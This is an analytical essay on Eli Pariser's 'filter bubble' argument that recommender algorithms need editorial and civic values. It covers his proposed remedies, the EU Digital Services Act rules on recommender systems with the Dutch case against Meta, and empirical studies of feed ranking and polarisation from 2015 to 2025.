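# Eli Pariser's case for editorial and civic values in algorithms

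## The 2011 argument that algorithms had taken over editors' work

Eli Pariser is an American political organiser and writer who coined the term "filter bubble". In 2001 he joined MoveOn.org, a progressive advocacy group that organises its members by email, and later became its executive director. His book *The Filter Bubble* appeared in May 2011. NPR's *Part 4 of the TED Radio Hour episode Reconciliation* (2016) lists him as a co-founder of Upworthy, a website that packaged stories on social issues so that people would share them. He later co-founded New_ Public, an organisation that works on online public spaces.

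Pariser writes about recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos, news stories and search results each person sees online. He argues that no recommender system can be neutral, and that the companies running them owe the public some of what a good newspaper editor owed it.

### How a personalised feed works

A recommender system first predicts, for one user and each available item, how likely that user is to click, press Like, comment or keep watching. The industry's word for all this measured activity is engagement. The system then combines the predictions into a single score for each item and sorts the items by score. A simple version is a weighted sum:

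score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment)

Each P is a predicted probability for this user and this item, and the company sets the weights w. The quantity the system maximises is its ranking objective. Suppose the software predicts a 20 per cent chance that a user will click on a cousin's wedding photographs and a 4 per cent chance that the user will click on a report from Kabul, and its predictions for likes and comments differ in similar proportion. The photographs come first under any positive weights. The formula has no term for importance, so nobody has compared the two items on that basis.

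The predictions are based on data about the user's past behaviour and about people who behave similarly. *The Filter Bubble* describes the systems Facebook and Google used at the time. Facebook ranked posts in its main feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which had three factors: how much the user interacted with the friend who posted, how heavily Facebook weighted that type of post (a change in relationship status counted for a lot), and how recent the post was. On 4 December 2009, Google began to personalise search for everyone, including people who had not logged in, using 57 signals such as location, browser and earlier searches. Facebook has long since replaced EdgeRank, but the basic design is still to make predictions and then sort by them.

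Personalisation means selecting different items for different users on the basis of such data. The filter bubble is the information that one person sees as a result. People have always picked media to suit themselves, but Pariser thinks the bubble is new in three ways: each person is alone in it, cannot see it, and did not choose to enter it. A viewer who turns on Fox News knows roughly what the editors favour, whereas a Google user in 2011 could not know what the company assumed about her.

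The bubble can also reinforce itself. In one of the book's examples, a man looks up an old girlfriend on Facebook out of mild curiosity. The software treats the visit as a sign of interest and shows him more of her posts. He clicks on a few, and her posts fill his feed for months.

### The argument in six steps

Pariser tried out an early version of this argument at Harvard in October 2010. *MoveOn's Eli Pariser questions ethics of algorithmic news filters* (Sims, 2010) reports that he said news was moving from a human middle layer to an algorithmic one, and that relevance "isn't the only thing that matters". Pariser gave a TED talk in March 2011, and published his book and a *New York Times* op-ed in May.

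1. Algorithms now select what people see, as editors did before them.
2. Every selection serves some objective, so no selection is neutral.
3. Ranking by first clicks and likes favours impulse over aspiration, and it hides news that is grim but important.
4. Democracy needs citizens who see important and uncomfortable things.
5. Newspapers once lacked an ethic of that kind, and they acquired one.
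6. The new gatekeepers should therefore write one into their code.

A gatekeeper here is any person, company or program that decides which information reaches the public.

### Selection without neutrality

In his TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, Pariser said that algorithms had replaced human editors as gatekeepers of information. He was disputing a view popular among internet enthusiasts in the 2000s, that the web had swept away the editors who controlled the flow of information. In an almost literal example from his book, the *Washington Post* gave a prominent corner of its home page on 21 April 2010 to a box that showed each reader the *Post* articles their Facebook friends had shared. But the handover was only partial. Pariser calls Google News a hybrid because it ranked stories partly by where newspaper editors had placed them on their front pages.

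Pariser uses electoral districts to show that algorithms are not neutral. American politicians often draw district boundaries to favour their own party, and reformers have proposed having software draw them instead, using population data and some basic principles. Pariser objects that someone still has to choose the principles. A program that groups voters by city will produce a different map from one that follows ethnic groups or natural boundaries, and the difference can decide which party keeps a seat. If nobody looks closely, the public may accept a partisan map because a computer drew it.

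He found the same gap when he telephoned Google's press office to ask what code of ethics governed its choices. The public affairs manager first thought he meant privacy, then said the company was just trying to give people the most relevant information. Pariser asked whether, for a man who believes in a 9/11 conspiracy and searches for "9/11", the more relevant result is the magazine article that debunks his theory or the film that supports it. The manager found the question interesting but never clearly answered it. Click data could not have answered it either, since they show which result the man would open but not whether relevance should be judged that way.

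This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that somebody always chooses a value. It doesn't show that the value should be a civic one, meaning one that concerns public life, such as informed citizens or contact across political divisions. A company could accept the point about electoral maps and reply that it has deliberately chosen to maximise its users' enjoyment. To justify civic values in particular, Pariser has to rely on his claims about democracy and the history of newspapers.

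### What clicks and likes leave out

Netflix in those years mailed DVDs to subscribers, who kept a queue of films they meant to watch. According to Pariser, researchers at the company noticed that some films moved quickly through the queue while others sat in it for a very long time. People wanted to have seen *Rashomon*, but on a given night they wanted to watch *Ace Ventura* for the fourth time. The queue recorded what people said they wanted, while their choice for the evening reflected impulse, which is also what a filter learns when it relies mainly on first clicks. Good editing, Pariser says, mixes "information vegetables" with dessert.

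The example shows that the two preferences differ, but not that the queue reflects the truer one, since people also fill such lists with films they only feel they ought to like.

Pariser's main example of important news that loses out is the war in Afghanistan. In *Eli Pariser on "The Filter Bubble"*, a Democracy Now! interview of 27 May 2011, he says people who run news websites told him that stories about the war get few clicks. These stories were also at a disadvantage on Facebook, where users passed news along by pressing Like, which is easy to do for a friend's marathon but hard for a war entering its tenth year. Someone at the *New York Times* told him the paper ran its Afghan reports knowing they would do worse than a story about Donald Trump.

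The book generalises this into a "friendly world syndrome", a term from the persuasion researcher Dean Eckles, in which people no longer see unpleasant problems. But Pariser also cites a Wharton School study of the *Times*'s most-emailed articles that doesn't fit this idea well. Articles that provoked anger, anxiety or awe did well on the list, while sad ones did poorly. He adjusts his claim, writing that filter bubbles produce an "emotional world". This leaves a narrower prediction, that dry, complex and slow-moving subjects such as homelessness will get less attention.

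Pariser had much weaker evidence for the other half of the worry, that people will stop meeting opposing views. He leans left and had gone out of his way to befriend conservatives on Facebook, but he noticed that they had disappeared from his feed. In the book, he writes that Facebook was "apparently" reacting to his habit of clicking more often on progressive friends' links. In the talk, he states this cause as fact. His evidence is one person's feed, and he offers no data from Facebook to confirm his explanation.

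During the Egyptian uprising of early 2011, Pariser asked "a bunch of friends" to search Google for "Egypt" and send him screenshots, and he showed two of them on stage. Scott's first page of results was full of the protests, and Daniel's did not mention them. The comparison is close to worthless as a measurement because Pariser chose two screenshots from a larger set and reports no repeat search by the same person, which would have shown how much results vary even for one person.

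In an earlier pair of searches, for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, one searcher got news of the spill and the other got investment information, though both were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast. The journalist Jesse Walker (2011), in *The Facebook Friend in the Plastic Bubble*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, remarked that the two had received different results despite sharing the same politics, which counts against the idea of sorting by ideology. The "Egypt" searchers had similar politics too. Walker also cited the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who had found no evidence that the internet was becoming more segregated over time. However, their study covered the sites people visit, not what a feed shows them, which researchers measured only in later years.

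Pariser may have cared less about this half of the argument than his readers did. In The Diane Rehm Show's *Eli Pariser*, a radio phone-in of 17 May 2011, he said he was even more concerned that people could ignore common problems entirely. Someone interested in baseball and Kanye West could live in a universe with nothing else in it. That worry does not depend on software sorting people by party. The two pairs of searches, whatever their value as evidence, illustrate it better.

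### Democracy and the newspaper precedent

*The Filter Bubble*, Who Built America?'s abridged reprint of the *New York Times* op-ed of 22 May 2011, argues that democracy depends on citizens' ability to engage with multiple viewpoints. It therefore matters if a baseball fan never hears about Afghanistan. Pariser's book gives a longer explanation, which he takes from the philosopher John Dewey. People's actions have serious but indirect effects on strangers, and a public forms when people recognise those effects as a shared concern. Few would notice them unaided, so somebody has to bring them to general attention.

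The internet writer Clay Shirky supplied a more modest version, which the book also reports. Newspaper readers always skipped most of the political news, but they had to glance at the front page to do so, and a big enough scandal therefore reached them. This version requires only that an emergency can reach citizens, not that they are well informed. A fully personalised feed has no page that everybody must glance at. Walker's complaint still applies to this version, because Pariser never looked into how much attention print readers had paid to worthy stories, or how large a part such stories played in the media diet of an average web user.

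Pariser used the history of newspapers to argue that gatekeepers can change. He told his TED audience that newspapers in 1915 did not worry much about their civic responsibilities. Then, he said, people noticed that a democracy could not function without a good flow of information, and journalistic ethics developed. He said the web in 2011 was at the same stage as newspapers in 1915.

The central figure in the book's account is Walter Lippmann, the American journalist and critic. In *Liberty and the News*, a collection of essays from just after the First World War, he attacked newspapers for joining the wartime propaganda effort. He wrote that no one could call democratic government secure as long as newspapers decided by "private and unexamined standards" what citizens should know. That phrase also fits a secret ranking formula. According to Pariser, the more credible papers, at Lippmann's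 urging, separated their business side from their reporters and began to champion objectivity.

Lippmann supports Pariser's case only in part, though. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he concluded that informed citizens capable of judging the major issues did not exist. He wanted experts to govern and voters only to vote out a party that was doing badly. Dewey agreed with much of this diagnosis but still believed in democratic participation, and Pariser sides with Dewey. A reader persuaded by Lippmann's later view will see little use in a news feed designed to inform everybody.

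Pariser also concedes that the press's ethic was never universal, that the demands of owners and advertisers always compromised it, and that it repeatedly failed outright. He adds that publishers adopted it partly because they were profitable enough to afford it. This last concession matters most because it means the ethic depends on money.

On that reading, Google and Facebook looked like good candidates. They were growing rich, and what Pariser calls lock-in (the trouble of leaving a service that holds one's friends, photographs and mail) gave them some of the security that a dominant newspaper had enjoyed. But a newspaper sold its pages as a bundle, so a dull report from Kabul lost it few readers. On the web, people choose articles one at a time, and the owner can count the readers of each. The book describes a large screen in the offices of Gawker Media, a blog publisher, that ranked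 articles by how many people had read them. The *Times*, by contrast, did not let its reporters see such figures. A company that ranks by clicks builds this kind of count into the product itself. The newspaper precedent therefore shows that an industry can acquire a civic ethic, but it is doubtful that this industry had the same reasons to do so.

Larry Page, who ran Google, told Pariser that he did not find the problem very interesting, and a Facebook engineer admitted to him that his colleagues preferred thinking up clever ways to keep people on the site. On the TED stage, Pariser asked the Google and Facebook people in the audience to encode a sense of public life and civic responsibility in their algorithms, to make the rules of selection visible, and to give users some control over them.

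### Who decides what is important

Several engineers and technology journalists were skeptical when Pariser put the idea to them. One asked who was to say what is important. Another suggested that it would be unethical for Google's engineers to value some kinds of information above others. Pariser replied that they do this all the time. When a listener to The Diane Rehm Show asked, "Who decides what we need?", he answered that at present engineers do, that the public mostly does not know their names, and that they work for companies that put making money first.

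Pariser's reply that engineers already make editorial decisions refutes the claim that they can avoid making them. But it doesn't establish who should make those decisions, or why anyone should make them Pariser's way. He did offer the start of an answer, which was to let users mark items as important, for instance with a second button beside Like.

A caller to the same programme, a 35-year-old named Kate from Virginia, made the charge of paternalism most bluntly. She told Pariser that he was "vastly underestimating the intelligence of the average Internet user". She said she knew how to change her Facebook settings, and if a search for "BP" gave her stock tips, she would click on the news tab. Pariser answered that the Facebook view she had in mind was itself filtered, though few people knew it, and that someone who has not heard of an oil spill does not know to search for one. His second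 point is a good one, but it also limits what user control can achieve, because nobody can adjust a filter to let in a subject they have never heard of.

Walker asked why anyone should trust the editors. He wrote that it was only an assumption that an editor picks the day's important stories better than the "messy, bottom-up process" of a social feed.

Pariser had already conceded some of this. He wrote in the book that he did not yearn for the days when a few all-powerful editors decided what mattered. Those editors had overlooked the genocide in Rwanda and put plenty of trivia on the front page. He wanted to keep their use of criteria other than popularity, such as importance and a range of viewpoints. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble*, an interview published the day the book came out, he said that the best approach was probably a mix of human and algorithmic selection, and that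 an editor's main purpose was to extend people's horizons.

He also denied that an editor with such aims overrules the reader. He admits in the book that he finds reading about Afghanistan a chore, and that he does it because the *Times* keeps putting the war on its front page. He thinks the paper is supporting his own wish to be informed against a more immediate inclination. This is a fair defence for readers who share that wish, but an editor who insists on Afghanistan is making a decision for readers who don't, and has to justify it by what other citizens need from those readers.

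Kathleen, a caller to the Rehm programme from Michigan, complained about a filter that Pariser himself ran. She said that after MoveOn's members voted to back Barack Obama in the 2008 primaries, the organisation stopped sending election messages to Hillary Clinton voters like her, although she had asked to stay on the list. Pariser was certain that MoveOn had removed nobody from its main list, but he acknowledged that it had tried not to send Obama appeals to Clinton supporters, who would have found them a nuisance. Facebook could have given the same excuse for hiding his conservative friends. Pariser said it was important to filter openly and let people adjust the result.

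## What Pariser asked companies to build in 2011

In the last chapter of *The Filter Bubble* (Penguin Press, 2011), Pariser describes what companies could build to meet the requests he had made in his TED talk. He takes his model from *A Pattern Language*, a handbook of urban design by the architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues. Alexander thought that a city which mixes everyone evenly ends up the same in every district, while in a "city of ghettos" people get stuck in one subculture. He preferred distinct neighbourhoods that people can move between easily. Pariser wanted the internet to work like that, so he never asked companies to give up personalisation. In Zócalo Public Square's *Your Results May Vary*, a 2011 interview, he asked for some personalisation, along with plenty of connection to places far from a person's own ideological neighbourhood.

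### Letting people see the filter

Pariser suggests that companies such as Google and Facebook appoint an independent ombudsman, as some newspapers had done. An ombudsman investigates readers' complaints without answering to the editors. The *Washington Post* hired its first in 1970, after Philip Foisie, an executive at the paper, argued in a memo that a newspaper could not expect readers to trust its judgment of itself. An ombudsman at Google, working independently of the engineers, could ask why the ranking formula favoured one kind of result and publish the answer, but would not change the formula.

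Pariser also asked companies to let users see and correct the profiles held on them. He imagines telling a site that he may once have been a surfer, a comics fan or a Democrat but no longer is. Google already had a "dashboard" for this, but he found it too confusing for an average user. Correcting a profile changes the data that go into the formula, and therefore the clicks and likes it predicts.

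He also wants sites to explain which parts of a page they personalise, how strongly and on what basis. A news site could show how many other visitors were seeing each article, perhaps as a colour-coded map of where their pages overlapped. Pariser had pointed out that nobody searches for an oil spill they have never heard of. A reader with such a map could at least notice that many others were reading about one.

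Google and Facebook objected that openness would give away business secrets, and Google added that it would help people cheat their way up the search results. Pariser replied that Google owed its lead to its huge number of users, citing a search-industry blog that had judged the results of Microsoft's Bing "highly competitive". On cheating, he pointed to Linux, which he considered more secure than Windows even though anyone can read the operating system's code. The comparison is weak because Linux users share an interest in closing its security holes, while a website owner who learns exactly how Google ranks pages has a strong incentive to exploit that knowledge. An ombudsman would partly avoid this problem by inspecting the formula without publishing it.

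Pariser doesn't think openness is enough, though. Companies would also have to optimise for something other than clicks.

### An "Important" button

In interviews, Pariser repeatedly proposed that Facebook add an "Important" button beside its Like button. Users could press either or both, and Facebook would fill the feed based on a mix of the two signals. He predicted that news about Pakistan would then appear more often.

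He did not say how Facebook should mix them. A weighted average is the simplest way. The formula and the numbers here are an illustration, not Pariser's:

score = (1 − w) × P(like) + w × P(important)

P(like) is the chance that a user will like an item, P(important) is the chance that the user will tag it as important, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a friend's post about a marathon has a 0.30 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of an "important" tag, while a report on Pakistan has chances of 0.04 and 0.25.

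| w | Marathon post | Report on Pakistan | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.040 | Marathon post |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.145 | Marathon post |
| 0.6 | 0.132 | 0.166 | Report on Pakistan |

The order flips when w is about 0.53. Pariser presents the button as a "fully algorithmic" solution that relies on everyone's idea of what matters, but the users' tags don't determine whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6. Someone has to make that editorial judgement. A second button would give the engineers more data than Likes alone, but they would still decide how to weight the two.

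The company would also have to decide whose tags count. If the software predicts tags separately for each user, a baseball fan who never marks foreign news might have only a 0.03 chance of tagging the report. With the other numbers unchanged, the report would then rank above the marathon post only if w exceeded 0.96. Counting everyone's tags together would put the report first for him at a much lower w, but organised groups could inflate the count. MoveOn alone had five million members in 2011 and could have asked them all to press the button.

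### Editors, tests and serendipity

Yahoo News already combined personalisation with editors. Its staff picked some stories important enough to show every visitor, and software chose others to suit the individual. The editors studied the click data but did not choose stories by clicks alone. An employee told Pariser that when an article on an important subject did badly, the editors asked how to help it find a larger audience. Showing some stories to everyone in effect takes a few places on the page out of the ranking. Facebook had done something similar on 2 November 2010, the day of the American midterm elections, with a banner that asked visitors whether they had voted.

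Pariser also proposed algorithms that prioritise "falsifiability", meaning that they look for evidence that their assumptions about a user are wrong. If Amazon classes a customer as a reader of crime novels and keeps offering her crime novels, it reinforces its own guess and learns little about what else she might buy. Under Pariser's proposal, it would show her books from other genres and see whether she bought any.

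He also asks engineers to design for serendipity by showing people topics outside their normal experience. He admits that this will often reduce clicks in the short term, because a system with an element of randomness will "by definition" get fewer. That holds only if the system's predictions are already accurate. If its profile of a user is wrong, an unexpected item can get more clicks than the expected one, and the result improves later predictions. A company that cares only about clicks therefore has some reason to build the falsifying algorithm. It has no such reason to keep showing news about Afghanistan to someone who reliably scrolls past it, so Pariser needs a civic ethic for that case.

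Pariser hopes consumers will eventually prefer systems that are good at introducing them to new topics. His argument about lock-in counts against this, because users who find it hard to leave Facebook cannot easily reward a rival by switching. He also proposes a Serendipity Prize, a counterpart to Netflix's million-dollar prize for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. It would go to the systems best at "holding readers' attention while introducing them to new topics". Because the prize would still depend partly on holding attention, introducing readers to subjects that bore most people would be a poor way to win it.

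### The slider and the citizen

Pariser's main proposal for user control was a slider at the top of search results and the News Feed, running from "only stuff I like" to "stuff other people like that I'll probably ...". It would show people that their results were personalised and let them set their own balance. Of all his designs, this one best answers the question of who decides, because it gives users control of the setting.

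A user with full control can push the slider to "only stuff I like" and never see Afghanistan again. Pariser's civic argument, that democracy needs people to see uncomfortable things, applies most strongly to the people who would do this. In his *New York Times* op-ed, he asks companies to let people "shape and adjust our own filters", and asks citizens to demand material that broadens their horizons "even when it's uncomfortable". A company that gives users this control can't make them seek out such material, so Pariser is relying on their consciences.

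Some of the conflict goes away if people use the slider to counter their own impulses. Someone who moves it towards unfamiliar material on a Sunday afternoon is making the same kind of choice as a Netflix subscriber who adds *Rashomon* to the queue, except that the feed will keep showing that material on Tuesday evening, when they are tired. The slider doesn't help people who have no wish to be better informed.

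Many people would probably never touch the slider. Pariser himself writes about what one investor called the "tyranny of the default", and gives organ donation as an example. Far more people become donors where they must tick a box to refuse than where they must tick one to agree. The company's starting position would decide the feed for anyone who left the slider alone, so the company would again be making an editorial judgement. Pariser doesn't say where the slider should start.

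### Rights over data instead of rules for editors

Pariser did not expect companies to do all this unprompted, and he thought government would probably have to step in. One possible law, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had considered in *Republic.com*, would have required websites to link to opposing views, much as the Fairness Doctrine had required American broadcasters to air contrasting opinions until 1987. Sunstein later dropped the idea. Farley (2009), in *Cass Sunstein once considered a “Fairness Doctrine” of sorts for the Internet*, quotes him calling it bad and unconstitutional.

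Pariser also described curation as "an art as much as a science" and could not see how the state could regulate editorial ethics without inhibiting experiment and variety. A legal definition of balance would bind every company at once. Balance may be too subtle for a ranking formula as well, but a company can revise its formula next week, and its rivals can try something else.

Pariser also doubted the Do Not Track list, which the US Federal Trade Commission was then proposing as a single place to opt out of online tracking. He thought it would probably let people opt only fully in or fully out. Services that depended on tracking might block everyone on the list, those people would soon leave it, and the industry could then claim that nobody minded being tracked.

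Pariser wanted a law that would give people control over their personal data, based on principles that an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published in 1973. EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices* lists these principles. No system of personal records may be secret. People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how its holder uses it, correct the record, and stop anyone from using their information for a new purpose without their consent. Whoever keeps the data must ensure the data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

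Pariser condensed these principles to four and complained that, nearly forty years later, Americans were still waiting for someone to enforce them. He wanted the law to treat personal data as a kind of property that people could not sell outright. His model was the French rule that lets artists keep some say over a work after selling it. He also called for an American agency to oversee the use of personal data, like those in most other industrial countries.

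Such rights apply to the data that goes into a recommender system. A user could correct her profile, or stop a company from using her shopping history to pick her news. The ranking objective would stay the same, since software can sort by predicted clicks just as well with accurate, user-approved data. Pariser's legal programme therefore supports his proposals on transparency and control, but leaves those on importance and serendipity to companies' goodwill.

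### What European law now requires

The European Union has since written parts of the transparency and control proposals into its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* quotes the two relevant articles. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language". If a platform offers options for changing those parameters, it must let users switch between them at any time through an easily accessible control. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things like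 a person's interests or behaviour.

Article 27 only partly provides the explanation Pariser had in mind. The explanation appears in the terms and conditions, which few people read, and he had already written that telling users they could work out their settings from the manual was no answer. Article 38 requires only an on-off switch, whereas he had wanted a slider.

The first court ruling on these provisions came from the Netherlands. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but users struggled to find them, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued their owner, Meta, in September 2025. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The judges reasoned that making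 people choose repeatedly wears them down and infringes their autonomy. They ordered Meta to preserve each Dutch user's choice and make the option easy to find, or pay €100,000 a day.

Meta made the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the cap on penalty payments from €5 million to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, though it said it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. According to Bits of Freedom (2026), Dutch users can now choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The ruling does not apply in other countries. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

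Bits of Freedom had also complained that the interface lacked essential functions for anyone who chose the feed without profiling. This is a milder form of what Pariser had feared would happen with Do Not Track, that services would make opting out so unpleasant that people would opt back in. The Court of Appeal did not rule on this complaint because the group had attached no legal claim to it. A chronological feed does not rank posts by importance either, so someone who follows only baseball accounts will get baseball posts, newest first.

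Fabbri notes that by late July 2026 the European Commission, the main enforcer against the largest platforms, had published no official interpretation of Article 27(3). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued some guidance on 17 September. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present the options equally, to avoid nudging users towards profiling and to respect their choice. They also advise platforms to stop collecting data to profile a user while the feed without profiling is on. This last recommendation links the choice of feed to the kind of data rights Pariser favoured.

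The Commission's recent cases rest mainly on the Act's separate rules about systemic risks. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Meta had not properly assessed the harm its addictive design could do to users' wellbeing. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* followed on 6 November and concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The finding is preliminary, and the harm at issue is to mental health, not public life. But it bears more directly on the ranking objective than Articles 27 and 38 do, because the Commission objects to a feed that responds to interest in a subject by supplying more of it.

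Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control the Act gives them. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on that question, including how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

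## Tests of the argument and its remedies, 2012 to 2026

In 2012, Pariser co-founded Upworthy, which tried to win attention for important subjects without changing any ranking formula. The site tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. Researchers later analysed 22,743 of these trials. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and positive words lowered it, according to the University of Giessen's *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*. The trials drew about 5.7 million clicks from 370 million showings, so one more negative word brought roughly one extra click per 2,800 showings. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* reports a 9.9 per cent gain for headlines that are negative and also play on group identity.

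The headline changed while the story stayed the same, so these results don't show that a report on homelessness can compete for attention with a cousin's wedding. They count against Pariser's "friendly world", in which unpleasant things get less attention, and fit the "emotional world" he settled on. They also suggest a drawback to Upworthy's approach, because a site that picks its headlines by clicks will tend towards darker wording whatever its founders want.

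### Whether feeds narrow what people see

In January 2012, Facebook's researchers touched on the filter bubble in a study of 250 million users, which Slate (2012) reported as proof that the online echo chamber didn't exist. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) later summarised the study as finding that much of what people see and share comes from friends they seldom interact with. That finding didn't rule out an echo chamber, because those friends may still vote the same way.

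The same three researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, measured politics directly in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, published in *Science* in May 2015. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave a political affiliation on their profiles, and 226,000 links to hard news, such as politics and world affairs. They scored each link by the average political affiliation of the people who shared it, so a story that mostly conservatives shared counted as opposing news for a liberal. They then measured how much opposing news users' friends posted, how much of it appeared in users' feeds, and how much of it users clicked on.

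| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing share of hard news if it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Opposing share of hard news that friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction by the ranking algorithm | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction by users' own clicks | 6% | 17% |

The reductions are relative. Among stories that friends had posted, a liberal was 8 per cent less likely to see an opposing one than an agreeable one. That would lower the opposing share from 24 per cent to about 22.5 per cent, a much smaller drop than the one from 45 to 24 per cent that came from having mostly liberal friends.

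In a reply that Gizmodo republished, Pariser admitted that the algorithm's effect was smaller than he would have guessed. He still called it "a pretty big deal", because it was nearly as strong as people's own avoidance of views they disagree with. His comparison is fair for liberals, for whom the algorithm removed slightly more opposing views than their own clicks did, but conservatives' clicks removed more than three times as much as the algorithm did.

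Pariser also used the study to support his other worry, that feeds push down important news. He misread it when he wrote that only 7 per cent of the content people clicked on was hard news. Bakshy and colleagues reported that users clicked on 7 per cent of the hard news in their feeds. They did not report what else users clicked on or how often, so their figures could not show whether posts such as wedding photographs were displacing news about Afghanistan.

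Critics objected to the sample. Christian Sandvig, in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), pointed out that only 9 per cent of users stated their politics, and 46 per cent of those did so in a form the researchers could use. That left about 4 per cent of users, who probably treat political news differently from everyone else. The Facebook researchers answered in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their sample made up 25 per cent of active American adults on the site. The percentages differ because the researchers defined "active" narrowly. Their sample of 10.1 million people is a quarter of only about 40 million. The researchers agreed that people in the sample were probably more interested in politics than most users.

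Sandvig also thought it made no sense to weigh the algorithm against individual choice, since users can choose only from what the algorithm shows them. He compared it to asking whether smoking or coal mining is worse for miners who smoke. Nathan Jurgenson, a critic who worked for Snapchat, argued similarly on The Society Pages that the algorithm's filtering adds to the user's own. Both quoted the Facebook researchers as saying they had "conclusively" established that choice mattered more "in the context of Facebook". In the June print edition, the claim covers only "the population under study here".

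Meta and outside academics produced better data in a set of studies of the 2020 US election. Meta gave up any right to block the results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, estimated the politics of all adult American users instead of relying on profiles. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. Feeds are therefore lopsided, but these figures don't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the user's friends.

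Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues tried to separate the two in another of the 2023 papers. They used an index of segregation that runs from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, where they share none. They reported that segregation on Facebook was high, and that it was higher in the news users saw after ranking than in the news available to them.

Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 study who had since left Facebook, disputed the second finding in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. The rise appears when researchers count audiences by website but not, on average, when they count them by article. If conservatives read one of a newspaper's columnists and liberals read another, the newspaper's website has a mixed audience even though each columnist's articles reach only one side. Messing suggests that Facebook may rank links to mixed sites such as YouTube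 lower, which would make the remaining websites look more partisan even if each story reached the same people as before.

Messing was defending his own earlier result, but his objection is strong, because González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warned that counting by website understates segregation. It also helps Pariser in one respect, because earlier estimates that counted by website would then be too low. This matters for Gentzkow and Shapiro's work, which Walker had cited against Pariser in 2011, because it measured segregation across outlets.

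Messing also conceded that the 2015 paper had ignored Facebook's friend recommendations. Friends make the largest difference in the table above, and Facebook helps people find them. No study described here measures how much these recommendations narrow the news people see.

### What changes when the feed changes

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) sorted posts by time instead of using the ranking algorithm for a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 campaign. They found that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. The users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

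Political content rose when a chronological feed replaced ranking by engagement, which is the best evidence for Pariser's fear that such ranking pushes down public affairs. Yet Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, and news 6.7 per cent. The chronological feed also let in more unreliable material, and Dutch users who choose the option that Bits of Freedom won for them may find the same.

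Nyhan and colleagues also tested a change closer to the exposure to opposing views that Pariser wanted. From late September to late December 2020, they compared the normal Facebook feed with one in which Facebook ranked everything from like-minded sources lower, in an experiment with 23,377 users.

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
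| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than opposing sources did, because a feed draws largely on accounts people already follow, and few of those lean the other way. People also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to each opposing post. Their time on Facebook did not measurably change.

Pariser complained that clicks record impulse, so another remedy that follows from his argument is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users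 then rated every tweet and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

The algorithm's choices were more partisan than the latest tweets and more hostile to the other party, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. For politics, this supports Pariser's story about the Netflix queue, since what the algorithm picks to keep people engaged differs from what they say they want.

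The researchers next built a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other side. Pariser wanted feeds to respect people's considered wishes and also to show them opposing views, but in this test, following users' wishes reduced their exposure to opposing views. The result may partly reflect the small pool of about twenty tweets. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more to choose from.

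### Whether attitudes follow

Most of this research measures affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other party and its supporters. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

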